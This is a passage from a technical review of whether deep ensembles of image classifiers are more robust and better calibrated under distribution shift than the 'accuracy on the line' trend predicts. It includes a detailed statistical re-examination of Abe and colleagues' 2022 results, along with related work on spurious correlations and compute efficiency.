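In Camelyon17-WILDS, models detect tumours on slides from a new hospital, which differ mainly in how the tissue was stained and scanned. This task has no precise trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance for a yes-or-no question, to 95% on the new hospital's slides.

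Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the spread, so it isn't just due to luck in individual runs. (An ensemble would instead average the ten networks' predictions.) Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images, reduced the spread considerably but didn't remove it.

Another possible cause is that the test images are small patches of tissue, and patches from the same slide or hospital resemble one another, so a large test set may contain few independent examples. Miller and colleagues explored this by building artificial CIFAR-10 sets from altered copies of a small number of images. Shrinking the effective size of the test set increased the variation in shifted accuracy much more than shrinking the effective size of the training set did. This makes the explanation plausible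 for tissue slides, but the evidence is indirect.

On CIFAR-10-C, how well a line fits depends on the corruption. The fit is nearly perfect for fog, but $R^2$ is only 0.44 for Gaussian noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. Each corruption showed a more linear trend on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, and Miller and colleagues could not explain why. Claims about ensembles are therefore harder to check against a baseline on noisy CIFAR images than on foggy ones or on ImageNet. They are also harder to check on camera-trap images, where the line accounts for barely half of the variation among models trained from scratch. The trend was even less regular when the camera-trap data were split differently into training and test sets.

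### A simple model that produces a line

Miller and colleagues offer a mathematical model in which a probit line appears. There are two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. In the training distribution, the inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud:

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu,\ \sigma^2 I_d)$$

The vector $\mu$ sets where the clouds are, and $\sigma$ sets how spread out they are. The shift replaces these parameters with

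$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants and $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the baseline function of Taori and colleagues.) The shift can thus move the clouds closer together, push them in a random direction and make them wider.

A linear classifier gives each coordinate of $x$ a weight, adds up the weighted coordinates and predicts the sign of the sum. If $\theta$ is its vector of weights, the sum for an input of class 1 has mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|\theta\|$. The classifier is right when the sum is positive, so its accuracy is

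$$\text{acc}_D(\theta) = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right)$$

The probit transform removes the $\Phi$. If we substitute $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ and do the same for the shifted distribution, we get

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D'}(\theta)) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_D(\theta)) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The first term on the right is a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction of the shift. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly close to perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so this cosine is tiny. Theorem 1 turns this into a bound. If $\theta$ is independent of $\Delta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

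$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D'}(\theta)) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_D(\theta))\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

For example, with $d = 100{,}000$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = \sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is about 0.004, which corresponds to less than 0.2 percentage points at any accuracy.

The theorem explains why classifiers trained by very different methods could fall on one line. The training method makes no difference as long as it uses no information about the direction of the shift. Pretraining on other data may supply such information, which is one reason pretrained models can lie above the line. An adversary who knows the classifiers and picks $\Delta$ to lower their accuracy can also break the trend.

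Real images are much more complicated than the data the theorem assumes, and the theorem covers only linear classifiers, although some nonlinear ones followed the same line in simulations. The theorem's line also has no intercept, so a model with 50% in-distribution accuracy also has 50% out-of-distribution accuracy. That makes sense with two equally common classes, but the lines for real data generally need an intercept.

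The model gives one prediction that Miller and colleagues could test. Suppose the clouds are stretched, so that the inputs vary a lot in some directions and little in others, and the shift adds equal noise in every direction. A classifier that relies on the low-variance directions loses the most accuracy, because the new noise is large compared with the variation already there. Two classifiers with equal in-distribution accuracy can then differ widely in out-of-distribution accuracy, and the linear trend no longer holds. If the noise has the same shape as the clouds, it affects every classifier proportionally and the trend holds.

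Images have stretched distributions of this kind, so the model may explain the poor fit under Gaussian noise. Miller and colleagues therefore added noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, meaning that it varied most in the directions where the images vary most. The $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good support for the explanation, though 0.93 is still below the 0.990 for fog.

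### Does the trend depend on the benchmark?

Later critics have asked whether the usual test sets produce the trend because they leave out the most harmful shifts. Their main concern is spurious correlation, where a feature is associated with the right answer in the training data but not necessarily elsewhere. If most training photographs of cows show grass, a classifier can improve its in-distribution accuracy by relying on grass, but this will lower its accuracy on photographs of cows on beaches.

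Noisy labels can reverse this trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits whose colour was a spurious clue to the label, with some of the labels wrong. The shifted test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Models that did better in-distribution also did better under shift when few training labels were wrong, but did worse when many were. Satellite images with noisy labels gave the same reversal, but it disappeared if training stopped before the networks had memorized the wrong labels. According to the published version of the paper, more data does not fix the reversal and may make it worse.

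A spurious correlation can also bend the trend. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a moon-shaped relation between models' accuracies on different subpopulations of the data. Baek and colleagues had found earlier that, where accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of networks follows a line with the same slope and intercept. *Accuracy on the Curve* confirms this for data without a spurious correlation, but finds that agreement and accuracy form separate curves when there is one. Where the lines coincide, the extra disagreement among an ensemble's members under shift can be predicted from how often they agree in-distribution. That disagreement has been proposed as the reason ensembles do well under shift, but in this case it isn't a separate sign of robustness.

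Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, make a more general argument. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that the trend disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked still show the trend, and they conclude that these are the wrong tests for robustness to spurious correlations. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a Stanford HAI article about this work, gives the example of a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so a model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients. A test set from another hospital where most diagnosed patients also have tubes would not reveal the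 mistake.

This criticism limits how far results on the usual benchmarks generalize, but it doesn't make the baseline wrong for the shifts where it fits. If ensembles have zero effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, the same is probably true on similar shifts, but we still don't know how they would do on X-rays without chest tubes. On a shift of that kind there may be no linear trend to compare them with, so effective robustness in the usual sense would be undefined.

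The trend can also hide the opposite trend in part of a test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between about 700 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. Their algorithm, OODSelect, searches for a subset of a given size on which in-distribution and shifted accuracy are as negatively correlated as possible. On chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 shifted images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. On a camera-trap dataset, it was 0.89 over all 6,122 images but −0.77 on a subset of about 1,000. The selected camera-trap images tended to show partly hidden animals or come from infrared cameras, while the rest looked more like the training data. The largest subset with a clearly negative correlation ranged from 6% of one dataset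 of drawings to 77% of the X-rays.

An algorithm that searches for negative correlations might find them by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues tested each subset on models that had not been used to select it. The correlations remained negative. On the X-rays, this was true even when the two groups of models had different architectures, though the strength of the correlations changed. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the hardest examples had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. However, the subsets were selected to show negative correlations, and a user may never encounter a population with the same mix of examples. The abstract of the published version is also more cautious than the preprint: the positive correlation "can be an artifact" of pooling different examples, rather than "is often an artifact".

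Salaudeen and colleagues also count any correlation above 0.3 as on the line. Even the 0.86 for chest X-rays corresponds to an $R^2$ of only about 0.74, a much looser fit than on CIFAR-10.1, CINIC-10 and ImageNet-V2, where $R^2$ is 0.99 or more. They didn't test those three datasets, so they haven't shown that large reversals can be hidden within the tightest trends. But the possibility matters for ensembles, because an ensemble that is exactly on the line for a whole test set could be above it on some kinds of image and below it on others.

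## The 2022 test of ensembles against the trend

Miller, Taori and their colleagues had fitted their lines to single models. In 2022, Abe and colleagues put ensembles on the same plots to test whether they have effective robustness. They plotted error instead of accuracy, so an ensemble with effective robustness would lie below the line for single models. Their ensembles lay on that line, and the same was true for NLL and the Brier score. This result is probably right to within about a percentage point of accuracy on the re-collected test sets, but the published statistics are less conclusive than the paper's text suggests and do not rule out a smaller advantage.

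### The models and the shifts

Abe and colleagues reused 137 CIFAR-10 networks from Miller and colleagues and the 78 standard ImageNet models from Taori and colleagues. The ImageNet collection has only one network per architecture, which isn't enough to build a homogeneous ensemble. Abe and colleagues therefore trained five networks per architecture, using ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Each CIFAR-10 network took about 3 hours of computing and each ImageNet network about 48, which is probably why they used so few architectures on ImageNet.

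| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Reused single models | 137 (32 architectures) | 78 (78 architectures) |
| Newly trained networks | 50 (10 architectures) | 15 (3 architectures) |
| Homogeneous ensembles | 50 | 15 |
| Implicit ensembles | 6 | 12 |
| Shifted test sets | CIFAR-10.1, CINIC-10, CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-C |

Each homogeneous ensemble averages four of the five networks of one architecture. Leaving out a different network each time gives five ensembles per architecture to compare with the five single networks. The reused models are grouped by similar in-distribution accuracy, and each heterogeneous ensemble averages four models drawn at random from one group. Its members can therefore differ in architecture and training, but a strong network is never averaged with a much weaker one.

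The implicit ensembles use MC-dropout or MIMO. MIMO (multiple-input multiple-output) trains one network to behave like several smaller ones that share its layers, each with its own input and output. The main text also lists BatchEnsemble, but the appendix counts only MC-dropout and MIMO models.

### What the plots show

Abe and colleagues fitted one line to the single models and another to the ensembles. On both CINIC-10 and ImageNet-V2, a single model and an ensemble with the same in-distribution error have about the same error under shift.

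NLL and the Brier score needed their own test, because an ensemble could be ordinary in accuracy and still have unusually good probabilities under shift. Much of the earlier case for ensembles also rested on these two scores. As far as Abe and colleagues knew, nobody had looked for effective robustness in anything but accuracy before. The NLL trend was less straight than the trend for error, but they could see no difference between ensembles and single models on either score. (They also tested calibration, where the trends are much less regular.)

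The appendix has similar plots for ImageNet-C, with brightness, contrast, fog and Gaussian noise at severities 1, 3 and 5. The 2019 benchmark of corrupted images had found that the gap between an ensemble and a single network widens as corruption gets worse. Abe and colleagues found that ensembles stay on the trend line even at severity 5, where they should leave it if the widening came from something that single networks lack. An ensemble's lead over one of its own members can therefore grow with severity even though a better single network would have the same lead.

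The evidence at high severity consists of plots without fitted coefficients, so a small advantage could go unnoticed. It also covers only four of the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C and comes from ensembles of four networks, whereas the 2019 benchmark used ensembles of ten.

Mixing architectures made no visible difference. If diversity among members gave ensembles extra robustness, the heterogeneous ensembles should have gained more than the homogeneous ones, but both kinds followed the same trend. The implicit ensembles also followed it, but this is a much weaker test because there were only 18 of them, all built on one design per dataset.

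### The matched pairs

Abe and colleagues also compared individual ensembles with larger single networks of similar accuracy. Their main purpose was to see whether ensembling and enlarging a network help on the same images, which is part of their analysis of diversity. For that they needed control models too, a second ensemble and a second single network for each shift. The accuracies are useful here in their own right:

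| Shifted test set | Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | ResNet-18 ensemble | 94.26% | 86.10% |
| | WideResNet-18-4, single | 94.28% ± 0.14 | 86.26% ± 0.17 |
| | VGG-11 ensemble (control) | 93.72% | 84.12% |
| | WideResNet-18, single (control) | 92.77% ± 0.18 | 84.61% ± 0.42 |
| CINIC-10 | VGG-11 ensemble | 93.44% | 67.88% |
| | WideResNet-18-4, single | 94.32% ± 0.15 | 68.84% ± 0.39 |
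| | GoogLeNet ensemble (control) | 93.68% | 69.10% |
| | WideResNet-18-2, single (control) | 93.93% ± 0.08 | 68.59% ± 0.28 |

(The single-model figures are averages over several networks. ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet are families of image networks, and a WideResNet is a ResNet with more filters in each layer.)

The two models in the first pair also have nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. The models in the main CINIC-10 pair are less closely matched. The VGG-11 ensemble is behind the single network by 0.88 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 points on CINIC-10. It therefore shows no sign of extra robustness, but this conclusion depends on how steep the trend is.

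The control ensembles show how much an individual comparison can mislead. On CIFAR-10.1, the VGG-11 ensemble does worse than a single network that is almost a point less accurate on CIFAR-10. On CINIC-10, the GoogLeNet ensemble does better than both single networks, even though both are more accurate on CIFAR-10. Taken alone, the first comparison might suggest that ensembles are fragile and the second that they are robust.

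We can estimate this by drawing a line through the two single models for each test set and measuring how far the ensembles lie from it. On CIFAR-10.1, the ResNet-18 ensemble is 0.1 points below the line and the VGG-11 ensemble is 1.5 below. On CINIC-10, the VGG-11 ensemble is 0.4 below and the GoogLeNet ensemble is 0.7 above. A line through two points is a crude baseline, but the four distances don't suggest a consistent advantage for ensembles, and their average is slightly negative.

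Some of the scatter on CIFAR-10.1 comes from its small size. Both models in a pair classify the same images, which cancels part of the sampling error. But if exactly one of the two is right on 10% of the images, the difference between their accuracies still has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.4 percentage points. CINIC-10 has many more images, so more of the scatter there probably comes from real differences between architectures.

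### How much the statistics can show

The overall fits use many more models than the matched pairs, so they should be more informative. Abe and colleagues give these figures, with standard errors in brackets:

| Shifted test set | Score | Coefficient, single models | Coefficient, ensembles | $R^2$, single models | $R^2$, ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Error | 0.029 (0.006) | 0.039 (0.002) | 0.883 | 0.848 |
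| | NLL | 0.120 (0.022) | 0.116 (0.007) | 0.864 | 0.896 |
| | Brier | 0.042 (0.009) | 0.052 (0.003) | 0.890 | 0.873 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Error | 0.105 (0.002) | 0.101 (0.001) | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| | NLL | 0.443 (0.018) | 0.428 (0.009) | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| | Brier | 0.159 (0.005) | 0.156 (0.002) | 0.985 | 0.991 |

They conclude that the coefficients for single models and ensembles differ by at most 1%. This is wrong as a relative difference in the first row, where 0.039 is about a third larger than 0.029. If the coefficients are error rates, the claim is right in percentage points, because 2.9% and 3.9% are one point apart.

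A reader might take the coefficients for the slopes of the lines, but they can hardly be that. The two single models in the CIFAR-10.1 comparison differ by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.65 on CIFAR-10.1, which suggests a slope near 1, not 0.03. The t-statistics in the same tables point the same way. In a regression with one predictor, the t-statistic of the slope follows from $R^2$ and the number of models $n$:

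$$t = \sqrt{\frac{R^2(n-2)}{1-R^2}}$$

The fit to all 434 CIFAR-10 models has an $R^2$ of 0.853, which implies a $t$ of about 50 for the slope, but the table lists 19. The listed coefficients are therefore probably intercepts, the shifted error each line predicts for a model with no in-distribution error. If so, the tables leave out the slopes.

The preprint's tables for CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10.1 also contain identical numbers, although models score around 68% on one test set and 85% on the other, so at least one table is mislabeled. The main text of the version that Abe and colleagues published at NeurIPS repeats the claim about the coefficients but leaves the details to an appendix, so it doesn't show which test set the numbers come from.

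If these numbers are intercepts, they fit only CIFAR-10.1. The VGG-11 ensemble has 6.6% error in distribution and 32.1% on CINIC-10. A line from an intercept of 3.9% through that point would predict more than 100% error on CINIC-10 once in-distribution error reaches 23%, which is impossible. The same calculation with the ResNet-18 ensemble on CIFAR-10.1 gives a believable 44%. The table above therefore lists the numbers under CIFAR-10.1, and the CINIC-10 result is based on the plots and the matched pair.

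#### Could a constant advantage be hidden?

A straight line has a slope and an intercept, and two lines coincide only if both are equal. Suppose that single models follow the line

$$\text{shifted error} = 0.04 + 1.7 \times \text{in-distribution error}$$

and that ensembles follow a line with the same slope and an intercept of 0.03. The lines are parallel, and every ensemble has an effective robustness of one point. Comparing only the slopes would miss it completely. Comparing only the intercepts can fail as well. If the ensembles' line has an intercept of 0.04 but a slope of 1.5, a model with 6% in-distribution error should have 14.2% error under shift if it is a single network and 13.0% if it is an ensemble, which is an advantage of 1.2 points.

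The p-values don't help, although the tables print all of them as zero. They test whether shifted error is related to in-distribution error at all, and nobody doubts that it is. A direct test would put all the models in one regression with an extra term $E$, equal to 1 for ensembles and 0 for single models:

$$\text{shifted error} = a + b \times \text{in-distribution error} + c\,E$$

Then $-c$ estimates the ensembles' effective robustness, and its confidence interval shows how large an advantage is consistent with the data. Abe and colleagues have published the outputs of individual models and of some ensembles, so others could run this regression.

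If we assume that the slopes are equal, as the overlapping plots suggest, the difference between the two intercepts is a rough estimate of effective robustness. On CIFAR-10.1 the ensembles' intercept is 1.0 point higher, with a 95% margin of about 1.2, so ensembles could be from 0.2 points better than the trend to 2.2 points worse. On ImageNet-V2 it is 0.4 points lower, with a margin of about 0.5, so they could be from 0.9 points better to 0.1 points worse. An advantage of more than a point is unlikely on either test set, but half a point, which could still matter in practice, is plausible on ImageNet-V2.

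These ranges are too narrow because they were calculated as if the models were independent. Any two of the five ensembles made from one architecture share three of their four members, so the 50 homogeneous ensembles on CIFAR-10 are closer to ten separate cases, and the 15 on ImageNet are closer to three. In the matched comparisons, ensembles of different architectures scattered around the rough baseline by almost a point. If that is typical of CIFAR-10 models, an average over ten architectures has a standard error of about 0.3 points, and a constant advantage would have to be about 0.6 points to be detectable.

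The fits also combine different kinds of ensemble. The CIFAR-10 fit includes 380 ensembles and the ImageNet fit 274, but there are only 50 and 15 homogeneous ones, respectively, so at least four-fifths of the ensembles in each fit must be other kinds, mostly heterogeneous. The coefficients therefore describe heterogeneous ensembles better than the usual homogeneous deep ensemble, although the appendix plots the two kinds separately and they follow similar trends. The CIFAR-10 baseline is also small. The table counts 54 single models, while the two pools together contain 187, and Miller and colleagues had used 1,060 for the same shift.

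#### The missing transform

Abe and colleagues say in their appendix that they fitted their lines to untransformed scores. They left out the logit scaling that Taori and colleagues used, and they didn't look for a transform that would straighten the NLL trend. This may be one reason their $R^2$ on CIFAR-10.1 is below 0.9, while Miller and colleagues reached 0.995 on the probit scale with a larger and more varied set of models.

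A straight line fitted to a curved trend can also make ensembles look more robust than they are, because the line is least reliable at the ends and ensembles tend to be among the most accurate models. Suppose the true trend is a probit line with a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0, and five single models lie exactly on it, with in-distribution accuracies of 75%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%. The best straight line through their untransformed accuracies predicts 87.8% under shift for a model with 96% in-distribution accuracy, while the true trend gives 89.0%. An ensemble on the true trend with 96% in-distribution accuracy would therefore seem to have an effective robustness of 1.2 points when it has none.

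In this example the error favours ensembles. If the real trends curve the same way, the missing transform was more likely to create a false advantage than to hide a real one, which makes the finding of no advantage more credible. But curvature alone could produce differences of a few tenths of a point between the fitted coefficients, so differences that small have no clear meaning. The problem should be smaller on ImageNet-V2, where the untransformed lines already have an $R^2$ above 0.99.

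The plots, the matched pairs and the intercepts all count against a large advantage, although older benchmark papers had described ensembles as clearly more robust than the alternatives. The weaknesses of these comparisons partly differ, and an advantage of several points beyond the trend would have been hard to miss in any of them. Abe and colleagues limit their conclusion to neural networks. They suspect it holds because the members are large enough to fit their training data almost perfectly, and that other kinds of ensemble, such as random forests or combinations of weak learners, may behave differently.

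### When an ensemble is still worth using

Abe and colleagues confirm that an ensemble usually beats its own members both in distribution and under shift, and they call ensembling a reliable way to improve an existing network. It needs only more copies of the same design, whereas finding and training a single network that performs as well can be difficult. But they warn against assuming that an ensemble has solved the robustness problems of single networks when the data are likely to shift. They call ensembles a "tool of convenience" and found only practical reasons to prefer one to an equally good single model, such as how accurate each is for a given number of parameters or amount of computation.

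Ensembles often do well on that practical question. Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models*, measured computation in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations needed to classify one image. An ensemble of $M$ networks uses $M$ times as many FLOPs as a single network of the same size. On CIFAR-10, they trained eight WideResNets at each of four widths and combined up to eight of the same width. An ensemble of eight networks of the second-smallest width reached about 95% accuracy with 80 million FLOPs, while one network four times as wide used 150 million FLOPs to reach the same accuracy. Most of the benefit came from the first two to four members.

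On ImageNet, Kondratyuk and colleagues used EfficientNets, a family of networks designed to get high accuracy from little computation, in sizes numbered from b0 upward. For small networks, using a larger network worked better than ensembling, and ensembles of b0 fell far short of b1's accuracy at the same FLOPs. From b3 upward, ensembling worked better, and two b3 networks were more accurate than one b4 while using fewer FLOPs. However, they left out the original EfficientNets' specialized data augmentation to see the effects of overfitting. Large networks overfit more easily, so stronger augmentation might have reduced the ensembles' lead.

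*Wisdom of Committees* (2020) describes the same pattern in more families of networks. For the same amount of computation, ensembles were more accurate than the largest EfficientNets (B5 to B7) and ResNets with 152 or 200 layers. Single networks did better at small sizes, where ensembles needed more FLOPs than MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, to reach a similar accuracy. The proposed explanation is that small networks mostly make systematic errors (bias), which all the members share and averaging can't remove. Large networks have less bias, and more of their error varies from one training run to the next (variance), which averaging reduces.

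Both comparisons used only ordinary test images, but their results should carry over to shifted images where the linear trend is tight, because the option that is more accurate in distribution for a given amount of compute should also be more accurate under shift. Someone with enough compute for either a large network or a more accurate ensemble should therefore choose the ensemble, even though its effective robustness is zero. If there is only enough compute for very small networks, a single network should be the better choice for the same reason.

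Kondratyuk and colleagues also tried to improve ensembles by giving the members different architectures. They used an automated search to choose each member's depth, width and other settings, and compared ensembles of one, two and three networks at about the same running time, assuming the members run in parallel. After full training, the mixed ensembles did no better than single networks. Ensembles whose members all used the best single architecture gave the largest improvement. They caution that this was one simple search on one large dataset, but the result suggests prioritizing good members over different ones for ordinary accuracy.

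The members of an ensemble can run on separate machines at the same time, so an ensemble may be faster than a large network with the same total FLOPs. According to *Wisdom of Committees*, training an ensemble also often takes much less total compute than training a single network with the same accuracy.

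## Whether ensembles' calibration under shift exceeds the prediction

Abe and colleagues found no clear sign that ensembles do better under shift than their in-distribution performance predicts, whether measured by accuracy, NLL or the Brier score. Calibration needs a separate test, partly because it was one of the measures on which ensembles had their largest leads in the 2019 benchmark of corrupted images. Under shift, an ensemble is usually better calibrated than its own members. It is often better calibrated than a single temperature-scaled network too, although there is less evidence for this. Testing for effective robustness requires comparing the ensemble with a single network that matches it in distribution, and the evidence from that comparison is inconclusive.

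### Why calibration has no simple baseline

The baseline for accuracy works because models with the same in-distribution accuracy usually have nearly the same accuracy under shift. Calibration error is less stable, because anyone can change it without changing a single predicted class. A network computes a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, for each class, and temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

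$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With logits of 4, 2 and 0, the top class has a probability of 0.87 at $T=1$ and 0.67 at $T=2$.

Suppose a network is right on 95% of in-distribution images and 80% of shifted ones. The table gives invented figures for it at three temperatures. To keep the arithmetic simple, the calibration errors in all bins have the same direction, so the ECE equals the gap between accuracy and mean confidence.

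| Temperature | Confidence, in distribution | ECE, in distribution | Confidence, shifted | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 0.03 | 92% | 0.12 |
| Medium | 95% | 0.00 | 87% | 0.07 |
| High | 92% | 0.03 | 82% | 0.02 |

In-distribution ECE is the same at the low and high temperatures, but shifted ECE is 0.12 at the low temperature and 0.02 at the high one. No line could predict both values from in-distribution ECE. The network seems most robust at the high temperature only because it starts out underconfident. Shift usually makes networks overconfident, and here the two errors nearly cancel. Signed calibration errors, which Seligmann and colleagues report for the WILDS datasets, would reveal this. Averaging also tends to lower confidence, so an ensemble can seem robust for the same reason.

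Networks that are underconfident on in-distribution data can become better calibrated under shift. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reports this for the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family as ImageNet images become more corrupted. After temperature scaling, the family's ECE rises with corruption, as it does for other families. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the same underconfidence in three newer networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. Between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for these networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for three older ones. A baseline fitted to the older networks would wrongly predict a rise for the newer ones. Six networks are a small sample, though, and the pattern may come from how they were trained. After fine-tuning on photographs of skin lesions, ConvNeXt and BEiT became worse calibrated under corruption,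 as older networks do.

Architecture also makes a difference after temperature scaling. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* covers 180 models from 16 families. At any given accuracy on ImageNet, vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT models, a family of ResNets pretrained on large datasets, and changing the size of a BiT model did not close the gap. An ensemble of ResNets could therefore look well calibrated next to an equally accurate BiT model and poorly calibrated next to a transformer. In most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated in distribution but better calibrated under shift. For some families, ECE followed classification error closely across test sets, along a curve of the form

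$$\text{ECE} \approx a \cdot \text{error}^{\,k}$$

with different constants $a$ and $k$ for each family. Such a curve might be a good baseline for an ensemble from the same family, but the paper did not test ensembles.

The usual estimate of calibration error is also biased. If a bin contains few predictions, chance alone creates a gap between accuracy and confidence. For a bin of $n$ predictions, chance adds on average

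$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}[A] + \text{Var}[C] - 2\,\text{Cov}[A, C]\right)$$

to the squared gap, where $A$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and $C$ is the confidence. For example, 20 perfectly calibrated predictions at confidence 0.85 have an average gap of about 0.06, and 200 have one of about 0.02. CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images, so with 100 equal bins there would be 20 in each. The bias is usually smaller for more accurate models, which slightly flatters an ensemble when we compare it with its members. It can even reverse a trend. Among the BiT models, ECE rose or fell with classification error depending on the number of bins.

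Good calibration on one distribution also doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, describe a classifier whose predictions with 0.9 confidence are right 85% of the time in one hospital and 95% in another. On an equal mix of these predictions from the two hospitals, it would look perfectly calibrated. They prove that calibration carries over to new domains in some simple linear models if the classifier is calibrated in each of many training domains. Their classification example requires more than twice as many training domains as spurious features. An ordinary in-distribution test set gives only one calibration measurement, so the result doesn't apply to it.

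### What Abe and colleagues found

Abe and colleagues measured calibration with ECE and with rESCE, which gives more weight to large calibration gaps. They found that single models' ECE in distribution correlated little with their ECE under shift, and said this ruled out any discussion of effective robustness in ECE. In their appendix, however, they report that ensembles have some effective robustness in ECE on CIFAR-10.1. On the other two pairs of test sets, most ensembles overlapped with single models.

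Their conclusion that ensembles are not effectively robust in calibration therefore depends mainly on rESCE. These are the fits, with standard errors in brackets:

| Training data | Models | Number | Coefficient | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Single | 54 | 0.026 (0.007) | 0.632 |
| | Ensembles | 380 | 0.007 (0.002) | 0.801 |
| | All | 434 | 0.009 (0.002) | 0.791 |
| ImageNet | Single | 93 | 0.067 (0.006) | 0.090 |
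| | Ensembles | 274 | 0.058 (0.004) | 0.113 |
| | All | 367 | 0.060 (0.003) | 0.111 |

(The ImageNet rows are for ImageNet-V2. The CIFAR-10 rows, like the error coefficients from the same tables, probably describe CIFAR-10.1.)

On ImageNet the line is almost useless as a baseline, because in-distribution rESCE explains only 9% of the variation in rESCE under shift among single models. The models form two groups by architecture, one with low rESCE under shift and one with high. A single line fits neither group well, and an ensemble may fall below it only because it belongs to the better-calibrated group. Fitting a separate line to each group would be a fairer test, but the study has homogeneous ensembles of only three ImageNet architectures. In the ImageNet plots, ensembles were no better calibrated under shift than single models with similar in-distribution calibration, which is evidence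 against a large advantage but doesn't rule out a modest one.

The CIFAR-10 trend is more usable, but the $R^2$ of 0.791 for all models overstates the baseline's fit, because seven-eighths of those models are ensembles. A baseline should come from single models, for which $R^2$ is 0.632, much lower than the $R^2$ for classification error.

The coefficients, which are probably intercepts like those for the other scores, even suggest an advantage for ensembles. If the two CIFAR-10 lines have the same slope, ensembles have an rESCE about 0.019 lower than single models with the same in-distribution rESCE, with a 95% margin of about 0.014. The true margin is wider because many ensembles share members, and different slopes could shrink or reverse the advantage. The ECE result on CIFAR-10.1 also favors ensembles, but it isn't independent confirmation because it comes from the same models and probably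 the same images. Lower confidence could explain both results.

The finding that ensembles follow the Brier trend also doesn't establish whether their calibration under shift exceeds the prediction. The square of rESCE is roughly the part of the Brier score that measures calibration. If an ensemble lowered rESCE from 0.08 to 0.06, its Brier score would improve by only about 0.003. Scores on CIFAR-10.1 are around 0.21, so this difference of about 1% would be hard to see in the plots.

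An advantage that small would matter most when the ensemble and the single network are equally accurate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compares two BiT models, one with 8 points lower classification error and the other with 0.009 lower ECE. In a simulated task where users can decline to rely on uncertain predictions for a fixed penalty, the more accurate model had a lower total penalty at abstention rates up to 70%. A more accurate single network could therefore be a better choice than a slightly better-calibrated ensemble.

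### Comparisons with the ensemble's own members

A January 2026 paper gives recent figures for an ensemble and a single network of the same design. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the ordinary test images and on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, the harshest level. They combined four networks in each deep ensemble and repeated everything with five random seeds. Their main interest was BatchEnsemble, a cheaper method whose members share most of their parameters. In each layer, member $i$ uses the weights

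$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top)$$

where $W$ is a table of weights common to all members, $r_i$ and $s_i$ are short lists of numbers that belong to one member, and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. A BatchEnsemble of four has 11.22 million parameters, barely more than the 11.17 million of a single network, while a deep ensemble of four has 44.71 million.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, severity 5 | ECE, severity 5 |
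|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 |
| MC-dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 54.7% | 0.308 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 |

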